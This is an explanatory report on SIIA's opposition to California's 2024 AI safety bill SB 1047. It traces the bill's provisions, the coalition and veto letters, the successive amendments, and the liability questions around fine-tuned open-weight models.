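# The Software & Information Industry Association's opposition to California's SB 1047

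## What SB 1047 proposed and who SIIA represents

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and guard against those risks before release. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a Washington trade group for software, data and publishing companies, opposed the bill. SIIA signed coalition letters in the spring, published its own case against the bill in August, and asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. He did so on 29 September 2024. A narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, became law a year later.

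### The scheme

SB 1047 went through ten rounds of amendment, some of which changed it substantially. Every version included a size threshold, safety duties for developers, a shutdown capability, duties for the operators of large computing clusters, and enforcement by California's Attorney General.

The bill classed a model as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Computing power is a rough proxy for capability. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, Wiener explained that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train it, while its performance on any single task is harder to predict. He put the largest models of the time at about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, so the bill was aimed at the next generation. President Biden's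 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold for its reporting rules. Later versions of the bill also required the computation to cost more than $100 million.

Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft and misuse and to write a safety and security protocol setting out which tests it would run and how it would respond to the results. After training, the developer had to run the tests and adopt any safeguards the results required. It could not release a model that still carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage; and harm on a similar scale from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a person. An early version let a developer skip many of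 these duties by ruling out dangerous capabilities in advance. By the final version, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* summarizes, developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

SB 1047 also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning to stop both training and running a model. The scope of this duty, particularly whether it covered copies on other people's machines, became one of the main disputes over the bill.

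The duties on computing clusters resembled the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. A cluster counted if its machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about eleven and a half days, so the definition applied to facilities that could plausibly train a covered model within weeks. When a customer bought enough computing power to train such a model, the operator had to identify the customer and assess whether it intended to train one. The operator also had to keep records and be able to shut the work down.

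The bill would have been enforced mainly by the Attorney General, who could sue a developer. Senator Scott Wiener's office said this would happen if a developer's irresponsible behavior had caused severe harm or its negligence posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalties and the conditions for them changed between versions of the bill. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

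### The case for regulating the developer

Three organizations sponsored SB 1047, which in Sacramento means they helped shape the bill and campaigned for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the research nonprofit that organized a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Encode Justice is a youth movement on AI policy. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group focused on who benefits from AI. CalCompute was its idea, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill.

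An obvious objection to the bill is that the law should punish whoever builds the weapon or mounts the cyberattack, and leave the maker of a general-purpose tool alone. Supporters replied that those acts are already crimes. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, and Lekas argued opposite sides of the bill in a pair of *Los Angeles Times* essays in August 2024. Last, who supported it, wrote that existing law applies after the harm has occurred, while SB 1047 would provide a way to prevent it, much as safety testing does for cars, aircraft and prescription drugs. Astral Codex Ten made the same argument using the example of a terrorist group that adapts a freely available model. The terrorists would not follow California's rules, but a company like Meta probably would. Wiener responded to claims that the risks were science fiction by telling KQED that people were already trying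 to cause such harms, and that the issue was whether large models would make it easier for them.

The sponsors added that the burden would be light. Encode Justice wrote that the bill promoted practices already in use at leading companies and spared smaller startups. This claim has some support. The Senate committee's staff pointed out that seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 that covered similar ground, including security testing before release. But the bill would have created duties that the Attorney General could enforce, and not all of the companies that made the commitments wanted that. The sponsors' argument also depends on the assumption that developers can find and block dangerous uses before release, even when other people later change the model.

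### Open models and fine-tuning

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for abuse, refuse requests and cut off customers. A model is open if its developer publishes the weights, after which anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and modify it. The letters about SB 1047 usually call such models "open source".

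*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the trade-off of open models. Independent experts can examine an open model, unlike a closed one, but people with bad intentions can also alter it more easily, and the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts so that it drafts them better. Someone else might fine-tune the same model to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Both are examples of "downstream use" because they are done by someone other than the original developer, who may never learn of them.

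Fine-tuning is also very cheap compared with the original training. The Assembly committee's staff illustrated this with GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words), according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the original amount.

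The June version of the bill set 3 × 10^25 operations as the threshold at which a person who modified a model became responsible for it. This was nearly a third of the computation that made a model "covered". Below the threshold, the original developer remained responsible for the modified model's safety. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee this, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." They proposed letting a state agency adjust the threshold as evidence came in. The final version added a $10 million cost test for fine-tuning, according to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), a summary for the Carnegie Endowment.

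A legislative committee that backed the bill and called its requirements "not onerous" also saw the difficulty with downstream use that worried opponents, including the trade groups.

### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a log of official actions on the bill.

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047 in the Senate.
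- 20 March: Wiener amends the bill for the first time.
- 2 April: the Senate Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–0.
- 23 April: the Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it, 11–0.
- 16 May: the Senate Appropriations Committee approves it, 5–0.
- 21 May: the full Senate passes it, 32–1.
- 18 June: the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it, 8–0.
- 2 July: the Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–1.
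- 15 August: the Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments, 11–3.
- 28 August: the full Assembly passes it, 48–16.
- 29 August: the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- 9 September: the bill goes to Newsom.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoes it.

Opposition in the legislature grew over the summer. One senator voted against the bill in May and nine did in August, even though Wiener had softened it by then. It passed comfortably both times, so the opponents' best remaining chance was a veto by the governor.

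### SIIA and its members

SIIA lobbies for its member companies. On its home page in March 2025, it called itself non-partisan and offered members the chance to help direct its policy agenda. It also offered a staff that could add to members' own advocacy or "serve as your government affairs team", which may be a large part of why smaller companies without their own lobbyists join.

SIIA's membership is broad, and AI developers would be only one part of it. FISD, its financial information division, put the total at more than 700 members and listed software companies, data and analytics firms, information services and digital publishers. That count is old, dating from Jeff Joseph's presidency, and Chris Mohr was president by March 2025. CEO Update's *Association Leader* (2021) profiled Joseph as the head of a group so varied that explaining what it was took up a major part of the job.

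The public material found so far does not show which AI developers belonged to SIIA in 2024. It also does not show how SIIA funds its work or how much of the money comes from its largest members, though trade associations generally rely on dues and events.

A membership list alone would not show that a company directed a letter. Companies can work through trade groups in Sacramento. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) describes how Google registered to lobby on 17 California bills in 2025 and publicly stated its position on only one, while it paid groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce to influence legislators. But that article concerns other groups and a different bill. The large developers had less need to hide their opposition to SB 1047 behind a trade group, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it openly, as Kohler reports. The industry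 also had no single view for a trade group to represent. Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, moved to measured support after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions.

Paul Lekas, SIIA's head of global public policy and government affairs, spoke publicly for the association against the bill in August 2024. Anton van Seventer, its counsel for privacy and data policy, was listed as SIIA's contact on the coalition's March letter.

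### How a trade group acts on a California bill

The usual first step is a letter to the committee about to hear the bill. Committee staff then publish an analysis that quotes from the letters and ends with a list of supporters and opponents. People in Sacramento call this a registered position. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list for the 2 April hearing had nine opponents of SB 1047, including SIIA. By the Assembly privacy hearing on 18 June, the list had grown to nineteen outright opponents, still including SIIA.

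The June list also included conditional positions. It listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as "support if amended". BSA, another software trade group, had chosen "oppose unless amended", a formal position in which a group opposes a bill but says which changes would end its opposition. SIIA had made no such offer and was listed simply as opposed.

SIIA's opposition to SB 1047 was consistent with its record in California. CalMatters' *Software & Information Industry Association*, a page in its database of positions before the legislature, links SIIA to 16 California bills, and SIIA's last recorded position on at least ten of them is "Against". The bills' subjects range from surveillance pricing to automated decision systems.

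A group can also go to the public with op-eds and statements on its own website. If the bill passes anyway, the group can write to the governor and ask for a veto. SIIA did this more than once. For example, it joined the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups in urging Newsom to veto AB 2655, a bill on deceptive election content online.

California's Political Reform Act separately governs disclosure of what a campaign cost, which none of these steps reveals. According to *Lobbying Rules*, from the state's Fair Political Practices Commission, an organization that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm must register and file periodic reports. So must an organization that has no lobbyist but spends $5,000 or more in a quarter on influencing legislation, for instance through advertisements. Legally, a "lobbying coalition" is ten or more parties that pool money to hire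 a lobbyist, so signing a joint letter does not create one. The quarterly reports list the amounts paid for lobbying and the bills concerned, according to the California Secretary of State's *The Lobbying Directory* (2023).

No California lobbying registration for SIIA or figure for its spending on SB 1047 has been found, but either may exist. Any reports would be in Cal-Access, the state's public database, where SIIA's 2024 filings still need to be checked. SIIA is registered as a federal lobbying organization, but federal filings don't cover state lobbying.

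## The coalition letters of spring 2024

SIIA entered the fight over SB 1047 as one of eight signers of a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, dated 26 March 2024. Ronak Daylami, a policy advocate at the California Chamber of Commerce, signed on behalf of the whole group, and CCIA (2024), another of the signers, posted a copy. The eight were:

- Association of National Advertisers: companies that advertise, and their agencies
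- California Chamber of Commerce: employers of all kinds in the state
- California Manufacturers & Technology Association: mostly manufacturers
- Civil Justice Association of California: businesses and professional groups that want fewer and smaller civil lawsuits
- Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA): internet, computing and telecommunications companies
- Insights Association: market research and data analytics firms
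- SIIA: software, data and publishing companies
- TechNet: technology companies, through their senior executives

Only CCIA, SIIA and TechNet mainly represent technology companies. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought only a handful of organizations had the computing power to train a covered model, so the bill would have affected most of the businesses behind the letter only as users of AI, if at all.

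SIIA also posted a one-paragraph summary of the letter. It first argues for leaving the matter to the federal government, then discusses vague definitions, the new state regulator and the penalties. It leaves out open models and liability for what users do, although both feature prominently in the letter.

### Liability for what other people do

The March text centered on the "positive safety determination", a developer's formal finding that its model had no "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if someone could use it to cause one of the bill's critical harms and causing that harm would be significantly more difficult without a covered model.

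The coalition's liability argument started from this finding, which required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The developer therefore had to answer for versions of its model that other people might make. The coalition wrote that a developer could not foresee every use of those versions, "let alone block" them, so liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm".

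The coalition read the definition correctly, but exaggerated what a developer had to prevent. The March letter refers to "any harmful use" of a model by others, while the bill covered only critical harms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff emphasized how high this bar was in their analysis of the same text. When someone committed a crime with a model, its developer was liable only if the Attorney General showed that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules, for instance by releasing the model without reasonable safeguards.

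The coalition's alternative also leaves a gap for damage by a model acting autonomously, one of the critical harms, because there may be no user who intended it. California's Civil Code, which the staff cited, already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as well as for deliberate ones. A rule making only malicious users liable would be more lenient toward developers than that general principle, though it was unclear how courts would apply the principle to a model that a stranger had altered.

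People with no connection to the trade groups made the same argument. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research lab Answer.AI, sent the bill's authors a submission titled *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, in which he compared a model to a word processor or a web browser. Howard wrote that the maker of such a tool cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it, so a law that holds the maker liable leaves the field to big businesses with well-funded legal teams. He wanted the state to regulate risky uses, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice. The coalition also objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications.

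### The "catch-22"

The March letter's most dramatic claim was that SB 1047 would stop frontier development entirely. The coalition argued that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they could not start training a model until they had made a positive safety determination, which required testing the trained model.

The text does not support this. The relevant passages of section 22603 are unchanged from March in the 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Subsection (a) required a developer to "determine whether it can make" the determination before training. If it could not but still wanted to train the model, subsection (b) required it first to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a shutdown capability, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write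 a safety protocol that specified its tests. Subsection (c) then required it to test the trained model and see whether it could make the determination at that point.

The Judiciary Committee's staff gave the same answer in their analysis. They added that most developers would probably be unable to make the determination before training, which means the staff expected subsection (b) to be the normal route.

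A developer could make even the early determination without testing the new model, if that model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be safe and be no more capable in general. This would rarely help at the frontier, since developers usually train larger models to beat the existing ones.

A weaker version of the objection is valid. Subsection (b) also barred a developer from starting to train a model if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Developers would have found it difficult to judge that risk before the model existed, but the requirement was far from a ban on training.

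On 3 April, the day after the committee approved the bill, CalChamber (2024) published an account of the letter's main objections, which did not include the catch-22.

### Open models

The coalition argued that several of the bill's duties made sense only for a developer that still controlled every copy of its model, and developers of open models do not have that control.

The clearest example was the full shutdown. The March text defined it as stopping a covered model, with all copies and derivative models, on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". It did not specify which person, so the duty could be read narrowly as covering only the developer's own machines or literally as covering everyone's. The Judiciary Committee's staff called it a "kill switch" and said it reached all copies on all computers, without mentioning who held them, so the open-source community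 had some reason to worry.

Shortly before the June amendments, Senator Wiener said that the shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and that the amendments would make this clear, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that he thought this had been the intent all along. Brookings' commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (September 2024) lists the scope of the "kill switch" among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented. That seems fair for the later versions of the bill, but less so for the version the coalition wrote about in March.

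The coalition's second example was incident reporting. The bill required a developer to tell the state within 72 hours about each "artificial intelligence safety incident", which included malicious use of the weights and unauthorized use of a hazardous capability. The coalition said this would require "monitoring of all downstream uses", which nobody can do for an open model. But the 72 hours began only when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that made one reasonably likely, as the coalition explained in the same paragraph. Its complaint that the bill did not define "unsafe" behavior was better founded.

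Before releasing a model without a determination, a developer also had to put in place reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. The bill required developers to re-evaluate these safeguards periodically, as reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. The coalition did not cite this clause, but it may be the best evidence for their argument, because anyone who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

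### The threshold, the penalties and federal policy

The March definition of a covered model included any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough computing power that it could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that many operations in 2024. Wiener wanted the second category to keep the law current as training became more efficient. The coalition replied that developers could not tell which models that category covered, and that size was a poor guide to risk, since a small model built for malicious purposes could be more dangerous than a large one built responsibly. The committee's staff agreed that this was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to work on it.

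The staff also partly agreed with the coalition about "covered guidance", the standards that developers had to follow. These included "industry best practices", which the coalition said were not yet settled. Wiener had left the definition open on purpose because the field was changing, but the staff found the language "arguably overly vague".

The coalition called the penalties excessive. A court could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million excluding labor, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million, so the coalition was right that the sums "could amount to many millions". A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

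The claim about "potential criminal liability" needs more qualification. It referred to the bill's requirement that developers certify a positive safety determination under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest mistake would not be perjury. The bill also treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements.

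Operators of computing clusters had the narrower complaint that the bill did not explain which company "operates" a cluster when several are involved in running it.

Finally, the coalition opposed the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would write safety guidance and review developers' certifications. It preferred to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its standards. President Biden's executive order already required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government and share their safety test results, and the coalition feared that California would add a second, conflicting set of rules. The staff thought the bill was generally aligned with the order. The two did share a subject and a size threshold, but the order mainly required reporting, while SB 1047 could keep a model off the market. Wiener answered that joint action by the White House and Congress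 was in doubt, so California should not wait for it.

### The May letter

SIIA signed another coalition letter on 8 May, this one to the Senate Appropriations Committee about the 30 April version of the bill. The letter, which SIIA (2024) posted, had ten signers. The new signers were the California Land Title Association, which represents the title insurance industry, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, an employers' association.

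Much of the letter was the same as in March. The main addition concerned Wiener's amendment of 16 April, which replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so that developers no longer had to consider whether they qualified. The coalition called this "a distinction without a difference". The coalition was largely right, because the definition stayed almost word for word the same and a developer without the exemption faced the same duties as before.

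But this argument undercuts the March letter. In May, the coalition wrote that a developer without an exemption had to meet "the exact same requirements" as one that could not make a positive safety determination under the earlier text. If the earlier text set requirements for developers that could not make that determination, then it let them train. The May letter omits the catch-22 passage.

The coalition had not updated all of its objections. It still complained that the bill did not define "unsafe" behavior, quoting the March definition of a safety incident. The 16 April amendments had limited such incidents to behavior that "materially increases the risk of a hazardous capability being used". They had also narrowed the covered guidance, removing the reference to unnamed standard-setting organizations that the coalition had criticized.

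Some of the other changes made the bill harsher, and on these the coalition had a stronger case. The new text expressly allowed punitive damages and required the Frontier Model Division to write more guidance. Developers had to set up an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who had raised one. The new text also softened the bill by giving the Attorney General discretion over whether to sue. The coalition also told the committee, which handles spending, that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars in a difficult budget year.

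### What the June amendments changed

The larger concessions on open models came in June, in response to pressure from opponents. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that opponents feared companies like Meta would stop publishing their models to reduce their liability, leaving startups that could not afford to train their own with nothing to build on. Wiener amended the bill on 5 June, and the Assembly privacy committee's staff proposed further changes for the 18 June hearing.

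| | March text | 5 June text | Committee amendments, 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test for a new model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Same, adjustable by the state from 2027 except for the cost test |
| Full shutdown | Copies held by "a person" | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for open licenses | Copies the developer controls |
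| Fine-tuning needed to end the original developer's responsibility | No amount was enough | More than 25% of the original computation | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Ruling out hazards in advance | Developer must consider it | Optional exemption | Exemption abolished |

The awkwardly worded exception for open licenses covered models obtained under a license that the licensor had not granted "on a discretionary basis", as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes it. An open license fits this description because the developer does not choose who gets the model. In its next letter, written on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, the Chamber complained that the wording was hard to interpret. The Assembly committee's staff replaced the exception with a plain limit to copies under the developer's control, and wrote that the open-source community could "rest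 easy" about kill switches. They limited incident reports on copies and modified versions in the same way.

The Chamber's letter also revived the catch-22 argument, this time against the exemption. The argument was weaker than the original because developers no longer had to seek the exemption. The Assembly staff still accepted that the bill put developers in "an impossible position" and gave this as one reason to abolish the exemption. They did not address the other route to training that the Senate staff had pointed out. Abolishing the exemption ended the argument, but it also meant that every developer of a covered model would face the full set of duties. The Chamber acknowledged that the earlier amendments had taken "important steps" for open source but still opposed the bill.

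The amendments did not settle who was responsible for modified models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the committee's fine-tuning threshold was slightly higher than the 25% rule it replaced, but for models trained with more than 1.2 × 10^26, it was lower. Under either rule, the original developer would still be responsible for a copy whose safeguards someone had cheaply removed.

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in July, notes that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, less than half the threshold, but that the bill could well cover its next generation. Meta would then have to give reasonable assurance that neither the model nor fine-tuned copies of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the only safe way to comply might be to keep the weights private. The article compares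 this requirement to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody will turn a truck into a bomb. Mowshowitz, whom it quotes, was content for weights to stay private, saying that if the bill stopped a company from releasing a model, the company should not have been releasing it.

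## SIIA's own campaign from August 2024 to the veto

In the spring, SIIA had opposed SB 1047 by signing coalition letters. In August 2024, while the bill was in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, SIIA began campaigning on its own. It published a newspaper essay, a short statement and a request for a veto. SIIA's main argument in both the essay and the veto request was that the bill required AI developers to do something impossible.

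### The *Los Angeles Times* exchange

On 8 August, the *Los Angeles Times* printed an essay by Lekas alongside Simon Last's argument for the bill. Lekas wrote that SB 1047 would in effect force developers "to anticipate and mitigate every possible way" others might misuse their models, and then to prevent that misuse. Lekas called this impossible, particularly because there were no universally accepted standards for measuring or reducing the risks of frontier models, and concluded that the bill would end up prohibiting the release of models "that can be adapted" to the needs of Californians.

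Lekas compared this to halting production of a prescription drug because someone had overdosed on it. The comparison doesn't help SIIA's case much, since drug companies have to test their products before selling them, and Last was asking for the same from AI developers.

In the essay, Lekas approved of state laws against intimate deepfakes and deceptive election advertising, and named predictive policing based on biased data as a foreseeable harm that lawmakers could target. But Lekas wanted the federal government to oversee frontier models through the AI Safety Institute, "without the specter of civil and criminal liability", arguing that the work needed "massive resources" that no state had. Lekas overlooked that the bill made developers run and pay for the safety tests.

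The mention of criminal liability was accurate on 8 August, though it concerned only developers that knowingly lied when certifying their compliance.

Lekas also warned that companies would weigh the cost of compliance against "the value of doing business elsewhere". But, as Last's essay pointed out, the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Wiener made the same point later that month and called the threat of departures a "tired argument" (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). To avoid the bill, a company would have had to stop offering its models to Californians, and Lekas gave no example of a company that planned to.

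### The August amendments

A week after the essays appeared, Wiener agreed to amendments that met several of the industry's objections. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The main ones were:

- **Standard of care:** developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, where earlier versions had demanded "reasonable assurance".
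- **Fines:** a developer faced civil penalties only if its violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- **Perjury:** the criminal penalty for false certifications disappeared.
- **Regulator:** the planned Frontier Model Division disappeared too. An existing state agency took over its main duties, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.
- **Fine-tuning:** nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would count as its developer.
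- **Testing:** developers had to record their specific tests before releasing a model, and no longer had to specify them before training it.
- **Causation:** a harm counted only if the developer's own activities had caused or "materially enabled" it.

Other changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, and auditors would have to follow binding rules.

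SIIA responded the following week with a statement from Lekas, who acknowledged that "positive changes were made", without specifying them, but urged lawmakers to "hit pause" on the bill and put resources into the AI Safety Institute. SIIA proposed no further amendments. It objected that a state law could "fragment the AI landscape", a problem Wiener could hardly have fixed by amending a state bill.

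Anthropic had made more specific demands. It had complained, for instance, that the Attorney General could sue a developer for negligence before any disaster occurred. Brice reports that after the amendments, Anthropic told Newsom the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms.

### The veto request

SIIA wrote to Newsom on 30 August, the day after the bill's final vote, in a letter also signed by the Consumer Technology Association, a consumer electronics trade group. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) repeats the arguments about missing standards, federal oversight through NIST and companies leaving California. Its central claim is also nearly the same as the essay's, that developers would have "to anticipate and mitigate every way that their models could be misused".

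The letter correctly drops criminal liability, which the amendments had removed. But it also no longer refers to "positive changes" and never mentions the amendments. It describes the developer's duty much as Lekas had before Wiener softened the standard.

SIIA also claimed that the bill would make AI less safe by restricting safety tools and red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and by steering users toward less safe foreign models. The final text offers little support for the claim about red teaming, because it exempted "reasonable evaluation" from the duties that applied before a developer used or released a model. A developer could therefore attack its own model without triggering those duties. SIIA's case would be stronger if it meant outside researchers, who would have fewer models to examine if developers stopped publishing weights.

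None of SIIA's three August texts uses the words "open source", although the coalition letters it had signed in the spring discussed open models at length. In its veto request, SIIA instead wrote that the bill would "effectively prohibit developers from releasing adaptable AI models". Customers can also adapt a closed model, for example by fine-tuning it through the developer's service, but the developer keeps control of the weights. SIIA's claim is therefore much more plausible for open models than for adaptable models in general. It is unknown why SIIA chose the broader word.

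### What "reasonable care" required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), does not support the claim about "every way" a model could be misused. The safety duties still concerned critical harms, not ordinary fraud or harassment, and excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The developer had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place.

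Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) points out that AI developers already owed this duty under the common law, so the bill mostly clarified how to meet it. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who supported the bill, argued similarly in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024). Replying to members of Congress who had made much the same complaint as SIIA, he wrote that a developer would not be liable simply because someone downstream misused its model.

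One stricter provision of the bill banned the release of a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and it did not expressly excuse a developer that had been careful but had misjudged the risk. It still allowed the release of models that carried a reasonable risk.

SIIA had a stronger argument about standards. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two California Democrats in Congress with long experience of AI policy, agreed that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) held this view before and after the August amendments, although they thought the amendments had improved the bill.

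The bill directed courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how thoroughly it investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of similar developers. With only a handful of frontier developers, that last comparison might not have helped courts much. Fines could apply to violations from 1 January 2026, but the state had until 1 January 2027 to issue its first guidance on preventing critical harms, so for up to a year developers might have had to judge for themselves what a court would consider reasonable. That would have been a real burden, but a much smaller one than having to foresee every misuse.

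### An example: fine-tuning an open model for weapons work

Suppose a company trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, at a cost just above the bill's $100 million threshold, and publishes the weights. An outsider then fine-tunes the model to help with building biological weapons.

The outsider would become a developer under the bill only by spending more than $10 million on computing and using more than 3 × 10^25 operations. At the company's price of about $1 million per 10^24 operations, $12 million would exceed the spending threshold but buy only about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The outsider would need to spend about $30 million or wait for computing to become cheaper.

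| Outsider's spending | Operations | Who is a developer? | Maximum fine for a first violation | Maximum fine for a later violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2 × 10^24 | The company only | $10 million | $30 million |
| $12 million, at the company's price | 1.2 × 10^25 | The company only | $10 million | $30 million |
| $12 million, at a third of that price | 3.6 × 10^25 | The outsider too, for the new model | $1.2 million for the outsider, if only the fine-tuning counts | $3.6 million on the same basis |

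The maximum fines were still 10% for a first violation and 30% for a later one, now based on the cost of the computing used to train the covered model. For a model that an outsider made by fine-tuning, the text does not specify whether that cost includes the original training. If it does, the outsider's maximum fines would be roughly $10 million and $30 million higher, respectively.

For the company to owe anything, the Attorney General would first have to show that it had broken one of the bill's rules, as under the March text. The outsider's misuse of the company's model would not be enough. A fine now also required the violation to have caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The company's contribution would also have to be material. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the outsider could have caused the harm anyway.

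The company's defense would depend largely on what it had done before the release. The bill required its testing procedure to address the risks of later modification. If the company had fine-tuned the model on weapons data itself, found that this gave little real help, and tested as thoroughly as its competitors, it would have a good defense. Its defense would be poor if it had never checked, or if it had found that $2 million of fine-tuning produced a capable weapons assistant and published the weights anyway.

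The $2 million case also reveals an apparent drafting mistake. The bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the company's duties regarding derivatives would not extend to the cheaper copy, the kind that most worries critics of open models. The sponsors' summary describes derivatives simply as copies or modified versions, so they probably did not intend this gap. The Attorney General could still argue that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

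If the outsider passed both tests, they would take on a developer's duties for the new model, but the company might still have some responsibility. Its safety protocol would have to consider whether someone could use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages. The bill set no limit on these, so they might exceed the fines. A developer could not use a license to make users responsible, because the bill voided contract terms that shifted liability in exchange for access to a model. SIIA therefore had reason to call the liability uncertain, and open developers had more to fear than closed ones. But the bill did not make either group liable for everything other people did with their models.

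### The Chamber's letter and the other opponents

The California Chamber of Commerce and thirteen other organizations sent Newsom a separate veto request on 6 September. Six of the eight signers of the March letter signed again, but SIIA did not. It had sent its own letter a week earlier, and no document found so far shows whether it also disagreed with the Chamber's text.

CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) argues that the liability risks would end the open release of large models. Its hypothetical example is a third party fine-tuning a model on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear data that the original developer had never used. It says the developer would have to make guarantees about this "years, if not decades" ahead, and compares the developer to an engine maker who is "automatically liable" for any dangerous vehicle that somebody builds around the engine. The fine-tuning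 example raises a fair concern about open models, but the bill neither required guarantees nor imposed automatic liability. The Chamber itself asked whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model if some possibility of a critical harm remained, a question that makes sense only under a standard of reasonableness.

The Chamber also complained that the definition of critical harm included automated phishing campaigns. The definition could have covered such a campaign, but only if it caused mass casualties or damage on the order of $500 million. On this evidence, SIIA's letter was more restrained than the Chamber's but less informative about who stood to lose from the bill.

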